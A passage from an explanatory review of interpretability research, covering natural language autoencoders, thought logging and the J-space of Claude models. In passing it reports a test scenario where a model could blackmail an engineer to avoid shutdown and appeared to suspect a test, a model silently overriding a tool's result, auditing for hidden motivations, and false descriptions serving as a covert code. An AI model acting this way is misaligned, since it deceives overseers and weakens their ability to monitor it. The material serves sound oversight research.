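This objective would reward gibberish if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose, which was another reason for introducing the warm start. The researchers also add a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with those it had after the warm start. The verbalizer is therefore penalized for writing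 strings that were very unlikely at that point, even if they help the reconstructor. Together, the warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor did not rely much on exact wording or order.

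### Rabbits, Russian and invented details

The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers then edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change Opus's rhyme.

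Since the edit put the word "mouse" into the description, it might simply have made Opus more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus's instructions included a reward for even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not introduced any numbers. But the original behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the experiment apparently can't be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

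The descriptions were most useful in tracing a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the reply began and rarely referred to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

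Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. For Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about people or other entities 28%, and claims about specific details 24%. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. They recommend reading for themes and repeated claims, and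 treating the rest with suspicion.

### Starting from false descriptions

Claude writes the warm-start descriptions by reading the text, so an NLA might just keep producing descriptions like Claude's. Other researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by changing Claude's descriptions and using Anthropic's published code.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every description. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the content of the descriptions, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage.

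This is because the verbalizer got a lower loss by using its limit of 150 tokens for words that vary with the activation. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart.

False statements can vary with the activation too. In the third version, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude Opus 4.8 later rated the trained verbalizers' claims about 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage.

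| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started on falsehoods ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made this NLA's claims very slightly more accurate but the control's less accurate.

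Most of the FVE may have come from a few true words. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last paragraph of a description deals with that word. An NLA trained on the last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

The false claims may also have worked as a code. If "Portuguese fishing villages" regularly appeared where "Latin American craft" belonged, the reconstructor could learn to treat the first phrase as meaning the second. The penalty would then help preserve the code, because it discourages the verbalizer from moving away from its warm start. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose the code, since an accurate paraphrase of a false statement is also false. So a description can be written in ordinary English even if the reconstructor has learned different meanings for its words.

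This result shows that a high FVE is poor evidence that an NLA's claims are true. Anthropic's NLA for Opus supports this, since its claims were much more accurate than the control's although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Because of that gap in accuracy, and because the experiment used one small model with a small training set, the result doesn't imply that 99% of an NLA's claims about Claude are false.

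### Picking out a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is the test itself. Suppose an NLA describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of the description identifies the state, and the second half explains what the state does. The reconstructor may need only the first half, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

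Šekrst and Geld give a second example based on the Dallas test. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If the reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each phrase, the two would get the same score. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness's description can pick out the right person without establishing what that person did.

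The steering experiments don't settle this, although changing "reward" to "penalty" changed Opus's behavior. Šekrst and Geld accept that the new word led the reconstructor to a different activation and that this activation affected the answer. But the evidence for this comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. It also remains unclear what kind of state the researchers changed. It could have been a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a tendency toward certain answers.

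Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. They deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, and removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than removing an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstruction score rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. Both differences were noisy, and the deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

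Their argument about the score is convincing, and the experiment with false descriptions suggests that the problem is even wider. Most of those false claims were about the text. That part of a description is supposed to identify the state, and apparently it can do so even when it is false.

Šekrst and Geld also object to how Anthropic presented the method. In the announcement's subtitle, Anthropic describes it as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and they fear that a regulator who reads this will treat a description as testimony. Anthropic warns in the same announcement that the descriptions can be wrong, and that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text the model is processing.

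### Evidence from outside the NLA

The NLA paper predates this critique but already contains the natural reply that nobody has to rely on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to generate hypotheses, then test them by other means. For example, they confirmed their explanation of the Russian replies using the training data.

In another case, they gave Opus an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, the kind of map of active features used in the Dallas test, supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

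Such checks are harder to find for the cases that matter most for safety. In one simulated scenario, Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. It declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the NLA's descriptions included statements that the scenario seemed constructed. There is no independent record of what Opus believed to check those descriptions against.

The researchers instead changed things that ought to affect such a belief. They compared tests with ordinary use, steered Opus toward or away from the idea of being in a test, and rewrote prompts to make them more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the NLA's output mostly rose and fell as expected. For example, they appeared on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations. Some of the changes from rewriting prompts were within the noise.

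Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. A state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting could give the same results. The steering narrows the possibilities a little, because the researchers derived the steering direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. But a state that represents the topic of testing would probably respond in the same way as the model's belief that it is being tested.

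Their remedy extends the rabbit experiment. An auditor would edit the part of a description that says what a state does and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behavior changes as the description implies. This would be easy to automate, but a failed prediction would be hard to interpret, since steering worked only half the time even in the rabbit case.

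### Better NLAs and harder tests

A later paper, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), strengthened the case that NLAs can identify what an activation contains. The researchers combined activations as in the old word-arithmetic exercise, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen", and gave the results to Anthropic's published NLAs for four open models. When they used the activations at the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. The combined activations didn't come from any text, so the verbalizers can't have succeeded by recovering a source text.

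*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests that resemble an auditor's work, using the open model Qwen3-8B. In one test, Qwen had to guess a writer's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a piece of prose. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of a few activations than from the document itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen had but did not use when asked directly.

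They also changed the NLA so that its verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions in the text. For the last 50 training steps, a Claude model judges the descriptions, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because a vague claim is rarely false. For example, a notice about a Korean language program was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement". The reward also can't do much about Šekrst and Geld's objection, because the Claude model is instructed to ignore any claim it can't check, including claims about the inner state of the model being described.

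Scores on all the tests improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen might have solved a math problem and when a piece of prose was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more.

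One of their tests comes close to what Šekrst and Geld ask for, because it concerns the cause of an answer. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with the square on a wrong option. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers ask it again without the square to find out whether the square caused the mistake. A judge then tries to determine this from an NLA's description of the activation at the square. Neither longer training nor the improved design raised the scores on this test. Bazzani and Mossing think this may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. If they are right, an auditor couldn't tell from even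 a perfect description of the activation whether the square caused the mistake, and would have to remove the square and run the model again.

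## Logging an AI system's beliefs and desires

Some NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 thought a scenario was artificial. That would be a belief, not just an active concept such as "test". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that listing active concepts is not enough, and that researchers should try to recover a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and desires.

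Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active in an AI agent that plans trips. This is consistent with the agent believing that the bridge is in San Francisco, having the goal of going there, or just reading a web page about it.

To identify an AI system's beliefs and desires, an interpreter needs to know how the system's concepts combine into a proposition and what attitude the system takes toward it. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that represents lenders as often refusing loans to some group might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

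### What a thought log would contain

Chalmers calls his long-term aim thought logging. A thought logger would take a description of a system's computation, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving its queen to f8 will win. It then adopts that move as a goal and makes it.

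For the trip-planning agent, a log could contain any of these entries while the same feature is active:

| Possible entry | What the agent would tend to do |
|---|---|
| Belief: the bridge is in San Francisco | Name that city when asked where the bridge is |
| Goal: I go to the bridge | Book a trip there |
| Belief: this page mentions the bridge | Include the bridge in a summary of the page |

The log could never be complete. An agent that believes the bridge is in San Francisco arguably also believes that it is in San Francisco or Paris, in San Francisco or Rome, and so on forever. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or only the occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. The second option would leave out dispositional attitudes, which a person has even when not using them, as someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

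Chalmers locates a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional attitudes in its weights. The agent can therefore believe that the bridge is in San Francisco while it books a hotel in Rome, even if none of its current activations concern the bridge. A logger that reads only activations would miss this belief until the bridge came up.

Chalmers would also like the log to record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. The mechanism can matter because two systems with the same entry may behave differently later. One might have memorized the bridge's location as a phrase, while another might use a map-like representation that also encodes which towns are nearby.

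### What makes a state mean something

A logger needs a principle for deciding what an internal state is about. Chalmers draws two main principles from psychosemantics, the study of what mental states mean and what gives them that meaning.

On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The bridge feature represents the bridge on this principle because it is active on text about the bridge and pictures of it. On the use principle, a state represents something because of its effects on later processing and behavior. Steering provides evidence of such effects, since Claude 3 Sonnet talked about the bridge when researchers amplified the feature. According to Chalmers, the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while the use principle often fails to determine which of several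 meanings a state has. Many theories now combine the two principles.

A system's beliefs and desires depend heavily on how it uses them. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about, assuming its beliefs were true. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett built theories of interpretation on this idea, in which an interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that together make the system's behavior rational.

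If the agent books a flight to San Francisco, the interpreter might conclude that it wants to visit the bridge and believes the bridge is there. But if the agent books a flight to New York, it might want to visit something else, or it might want to visit the bridge and falsely believe the bridge is in New York. Asking the agent where the bridge is would help, as long as it answers sincerely.

Davidson allowed his interpreter only behavior as evidence. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and what his words mean. Nobody has that much information about a person, but researchers can record every weight and activation of a neural network. Chalmers proposes the same exercise for AI systems, using computational facts instead of physical ones.

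This would work if someone had a complete psychosemantic theory, but Chalmers acknowledges that nobody is close to one. He expects partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, and thinks AI research may help develop them.

### How far current methods get

**Causal tracing** finds where a network handles a fact. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupt the activations for the tower's name so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations layer by layer to see which ones bring the answer back. They can make the model say "Rome", and even advise visitors to fly there, by retraining a layer that matters. Chalmers counts this as propositional interpretability, but he notes that the change is fragile, since the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles only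 one fact at a time, which someone has to choose in advance.

Probes can test for whole propositions. Chalmers interprets the Othello-GPT probes as detecting propositions such as "there is a black tile on e4", and the interventions as further evidence that the network itself represented them. A probe for "the bridge is in San Francisco" would need its own labeled examples. One newer method avoids training a probe for each proposition by using separate probes for names and countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country, so it can output propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But all these probes are meant to detect something like belief. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need independent information about the system's goals.

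Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, which Chalmers considers their main advantage for logging. Researchers could run one alongside a model and record which features are active for each token. He calls this feature logging, and it could become concept logging if researchers could tell which features stand for concepts. A feature for sycophancy, for example, may indicate that the model is flattering someone even if the model has no concept of flattery. Recording propositions would be harder. With 1,000 landmarks and 1,000 cities, there are a million propositions of the form "this landmark is in this city", so an autoencoder can't have a feature for every proposition a model might represent. Researchers would need to find out how the features for "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" combine into a proposition.

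**Chain of thought**, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can state goals and probabilities in sentences. For example, an agent might write "I want to see the bridge, so I'll look for flights", which could be copied into the log. But Chalmers cites evidence that such reasoning is often an inaccurate account of why a model gave its answer. It may also leave out important attitudes, and it can't serve as a log for systems that don't reason this way.

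### Churchland's challenge

Chalmers assumes that an AI system has beliefs and desires, or something like them. Churchland argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) that even people may not have them.

He starts by claiming that everyday psychology is a theory. People explain behavior with rough laws. For example, if someone wants to see the bridge and believes she could do so by flying to San Francisco, she will fly there, provided she can and has no conflicting desires. These laws are about propositions, much as the laws of physics are about numbers, such as masses and forces. Like any theory, everyday psychology could be false, and beliefs could turn out not to exist, like the spirits that alchemists thought gave metals their properties.

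Churchland gives three reasons to take this possibility seriously. Everyday psychology explains little about mental illness, sleep, memory or how a person catches a ball on the run. It has particular trouble explaining how infants learn, since handling propositions is itself something they have to learn. Second, it has stagnated, since people are barely better at explaining one another in these terms than Sophocles was. Third, it fits poorly with the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly form a single account of human beings, and beliefs and desires have no clear place in it.

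The explanatory gaps are the weakest of these reasons, since a theory can correctly explain why someone flew to San Francisco without explaining sleep. Churchland himself says the gaps don't yet show that everyday psychology is false. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* argues against the third reason that biologists did not have to abandon classical genetics when it failed to reduce to molecular genetics, and that the same could be true of everyday psychology.

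Churchland speculates that a future neuroscience might describe mental states as shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, and that people might learn to describe their own states in these terms. A sentence someone asserts would be a one-dimensional projection of such a shape. It would carry real information but omit most of what determines the person's behavior. If he is right, an entry in a thought log could be as accurate, and as incomplete, as a single score along the "bridge" direction.

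### Networks without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, make a narrower argument about neural networks. In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate states, and each can have its own effects. Henry can forget that his keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. A detective who concludes that the butler lied may have relied on his belief that the hotel was closed, his belief that the train wasn't running, or both, and there is normally a fact about which beliefs he relied on.

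To show how a network might lack such states, they trained one with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge whether 16 propositions were true. The first eight inputs encoded the subject and the other eight encoded the rest of the sentence, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. The network learned to output close to 1 for true propositions and close to 0 for false ones. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs" to be true, although that proposition was not in its training data.

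Every weight in this network helps to encode many propositions, and many weights contribute to every answer, so no part of the network stores "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition influenced a particular answer. They trained a second network with one extra proposition, "Fish have eggs", and the two networks differed throughout. Some of these differences may have come from training a new network rather than from adding the proposition. A better test would have been to add the proposition by changing the first network as little as possible.

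Ramsey and colleagues also considered the proposal that beliefs are activation patterns, but rejected it because beliefs last for years and activations don't. They then considered a second proposal, that lasting beliefs are dispositions to produce these patterns. They objected that the dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another stays idle. Chalmers's division between activations and weights closely resembles this second proposal, and he refers readers to their paper without answering the objection in detail.

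They concluded only that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs. They also conceded that discovering a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument.

Later experiments provide part of such a code. In the Dallas test, suppressing the group of features for "Texas" gave researchers evidence about whether that concept contributed to a particular answer. But the argument concerns stored propositions, and "Texas" is a concept that was active only briefly. The Eiffel Tower edit is closer because it changes one stored fact, but a belief that the tower is in Rome should affect answers about Rome as well as answers about the tower.

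The argument has less force against language agents, programs that use a language model to write and consult notes in ordinary English, because someone could delete the note "The bridge is in San Francisco" without changing the others. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes English as these agents' language of thought and argues that many theories of belief imply that they can have beliefs. The language model also stores information in its weights, though, which might include the bridge's location even after the note is deleted.

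### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI, and would replace them where necessary with generalized propositional attitudes. These could include new kinds of attitude, and contents that no sentence captures well, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings. A log might then need new notation. He doubts that anyone can do without representational notions altogether, because it is hard to explain people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world.

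Churchland attacked a similar defense in 1981. He imagined an alchemist who saves the spirit of mercury by redefining it as whatever makes a substance shine and melt when heated. The redefined spirit exists, but the theory is no better. Researchers could likewise save generalized attitudes by defining them loosely enough, without improving the theory. We don't yet know whether these attitudes do better than the redefined spirit. That depends partly on whether log entries would predict what a system does in new situations. Chalmers concedes that a description of the algorithm will often predict behavior better, but he argues that attitudes would still be easier to understand, give reasons for actions and reveal patterns that the algorithm obscures.

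He answers the argument from distributed storage by saying that a system can have attitudes even if its design isn't built around them. Bogdan supports this by denying that everyday psychology requires any particular architecture of the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the case to quantum physics, which makes no mention of tables or chairs but doesn't show that there are none. This seems a good reply to the claim that networks can't have beliefs. It is less helpful to someone building a logger, who needs to detect a particular belief and, ideally, show that it affected a decision. Doing that depends on how large models store and combine propositions, which remains mostly unknown.

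Another objection is that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers responds by separating attitudes from minds. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Researchers can study such states without deciding whether the thermostat has a mind. This reply needs no new evidence because it is a choice about how to use words. But it means that a log entry such as "Goal: I go to the bridge" would not show that the agent wants anything in the sense that a person does.

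Whether AI systems have beliefs in the fuller sense remains disputed. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, accepts saying that a bare language model encodes knowledge but considers it misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have the mental representations and dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require, and call the data "not decisive".

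The content of a belief may also depend on facts outside the system. If a distant planet had an exact replica of the Golden Gate Bridge and an exact copy of the agent, the two agents would have the same activations but beliefs about different bridges. Chalmers suggests giving the logger facts about the environment, or having it record a description that fits both cases, such as "the orange suspension bridge near here". If a model places the bridge in different cities depending on the wording of the question, he would say that it makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief.

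### Thought logging by 2026

Chalmers expects the project to take decades, and *Philosopher David Chalmers*, a summary on the AI news site The Decoder, describes it as unclear whether and how thought logging can work in practice. Natural language autoencoders already do part of this, since they turn activations into open-ended text that sometimes attributes suspicions or plans to a model. But a thought logger would also have to establish whether a state is a belief, and steering with an edited description doesn't reveal that, as the experiment with "reward" and "penalty" illustrated.

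Logging an AI system's beliefs and desires would also require establishing whose they are. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk from May 2026, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the AI systems people talk to, and identifies each system with a conversation and its memory instead of with the underlying model. On this view, one model could support many agents at once. They would share whatever its weights store about the bridge's location, but perhaps only one would have the goal of going there.

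To test whether a logger records goals correctly, researchers would need systems whose goals they already know. They could train a model to have a hidden motivation, as Anthropic did for its auditing test. But researchers can tell from the training data only which goal the developers tried to instill, and the model may have learned a slightly different one.

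## Measuring how much of a model's state can be put into words

A thought logger would record a system's states from the outside, whether or not the system could report them. Researchers can also study how much of its state a model could report if asked. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that a small part of a concept's representation drives what the model reports about it. The model also uses a good deal of information in a form it cannot report.

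### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A transformer predicts its next token by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation *h* from an earlier layer:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranking of the tokens that the model would favor if it skipped the remaining layers. This works well in late layers, which change the stream relatively little. Earlier layers represent the same things along different directions, so the ranking is mostly noise. For a prompt that Sonnet could answer with "red" only by first identifying Mars, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" for more than half of the network's depth.

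The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers usually do. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation *h*(*t*) at position *t* would alter the final stream *g*(*t*′) at that position and at each later one. A Jacobian matrix lists these rates of change, and the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

*J* = average of ∂*g*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

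Jacobian lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Each layer has its own *J*. If *J* left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose activations have only two entries, and in the final layer the first entry favors "spider" and the second favors "web". The logit lens decodes an earlier activation of (0, 3) as "web". Now suppose that adding 0.01 to the second entry at this earlier layer raises the final first entry by 0.02 in half of all contexts and by nothing in the other half, for an average rate of 1. If the change has no average effect on the final second entry, the Jacobian lens gives "spider" a score of 3 and "web" a score of 0, before rescaling.

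Averaging matters because an activation may promote a word for reasons specific to one context. It leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model use the word, now or later. On the Mars prompt, the top word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" over successive layers. The tuned lens, an older method, uses a matrix trained to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the next token better at every layer, but on this prompt it gave "red" from early on and missed Mars. Training a method to predict the answer better can therefore make it worse at revealing intermediate steps.

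### The J-space

The Jacobian lens provides one direction per token at each layer. These directions form a dictionary like a sparse autoencoder's, except that every entry has a name. But there are more tokens than dimensions, so researchers could rebuild any activation exactly by using enough of these directions, including the parts of the activation that have nothing to do with words.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything they can build by adding up a few word directions with positive weights, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the closest copy they can build this way, and the remainder is the difference between the activation and that copy. Beyond about 25 directions, adding another word direction typically improved the copy no more than adding a random direction did. The limit is partly a convention, but at the typical number of active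 directions, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

The J-space has readable content only in the middle of the network. The lens gives noise in about the first third of the network, and mostly gives the next token in the last few layers.

### Swapping the two parts of a concept

The researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Sonnet answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with one of equal size along the "Rugby" direction, Sonnet answered "Rugby".

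This shows that the word direction can control the report, but other parts of the activation might do so equally well. To compare them, the researchers built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded Sonnet's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 16 word directions, called the J-space part, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. The researchers then repeated the swaps in 14 categories, scaling every change to the same size.

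| What the researchers swapped | Trials with the new concept among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% may have been indirect, with later layers detecting the concept in the remainder and writing it into the J-space. To prevent this, the researchers recorded how strongly the relevant word directions were active in an undisturbed run, then held them at those values at every position and layer while swapping the remainder. The success rate then fell to zero.

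The 59% and 5% compare the two parts after scaling them to equal strength, which they don't have in ordinary processing. If a share of variance is a share of squared length, the J-space part is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The clamp is better evidence that these reports depend on the J-space, because it removed the remainder's effect.

The result is also partly circular, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. Intermediate steps that the model never puts into words are a harder test. When Sonnet was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens before the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". For 90 such prompts, the researchers represented the unspoken step with a probe and split the probe into a J-space part and a remainder, as before. Swapping the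 J-space part produced the expected new answer 61% of the time, although that part held only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping the remainder produced it 28% of the time, and only 6% with the clamp.

The researchers also planted concepts in Sonnet's activations. They told Sonnet that someone might have implanted a thought, asked what it detected, and wrote the start of its answer for it, claiming to have found one. Without any injection, Sonnet's most likely next word was "elephant", which had already appeared in the lens output while Sonnet was reading the question. When they added the "lightning" direction during the question, Sonnet named lightning, and only where the answer called for it. Sonnet named the planted concept in most trials. Injecting the J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as often as injecting the word direction, while injecting the remainder rarely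 worked, even at several times the strength. Since the researchers supplied the claim of detection, these trials test whether Sonnet can name a planted concept, but not whether it notices that anyone planted one.

### Using tense without naming it

In another experiment, Sonnet read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name that word's part of speech. The passage called for an adjective. When asked to predict the word, Sonnet chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the top ten words in the lens at any position in the passage. When asked for the part of speech, Sonnet answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions.

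Tense gave the same result. When Sonnet only had to continue a passage about past events, its next word fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. Sonnet also used the tense when asked when the events took place, and only then did "past" enter the J-space.

A word's absence from the lens doesn't prove that the J-space plays no part, so the researchers also intervened. They returned to the line-length task, in which an earlier Claude model tracked the character count as a position along a curve. When Sonnet continued the text, it started new lines at about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the length of a line in one passage, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Sonnet never wrote a number.

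The researchers then replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The two answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks did not move. Results were similar across 11 passages.

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. While Sonnet worked with a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whichever task it was given. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Sonnet name the wrong language and give "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But Sonnet still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. So the lens needs the same causal checks as an ordinary probe.

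Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length result to blindsight, in which people with damaged vision can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing. The result also resembles a cyclist's know-how, because the information guides what Sonnet does without being in a form it can report. But the information is about a piece of text, whereas non-propositional self-knowledge would have to be about Sonnet's own states.

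### What Sonnet could do without the J-space

The researchers suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that Sonnet was likely to output next, so that the test would interfere with silent reasoning more than with output.

Even under the heaviest suppression, Sonnet scored about as well as usual on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgments and questions whose answers were in a passage. Its score on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. It became worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarizing, translating, solving analogies and writing sonnets. Its math scores fell less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text instead of the J-space.

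The line between the two groups is not obvious. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. But suppression also brought Sonnet below Haiku on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, possibly because TriviaQA requires a model to produce the answer, while a multiple-choice test only requires it to recognize one.

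Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as mostly automatic, but concede that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in language models. That definition would be usable, but the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and no experiment could confirm it.

Under milder suppression, Sonnet could still narrate its stream of consciousness fluently, but its writing became more detached and mechanical. The same happened when it described an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, not only Sonnet's descriptions of itself.

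### Reportable content the lens may miss

Sonnet may be able to report more than 6% to 7% of its state. That figure is a share of variance, which measures how large a component is, not how much information it carries, so a small component may hold a lot of detail. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, appears as two separate words that a reader has to put together.

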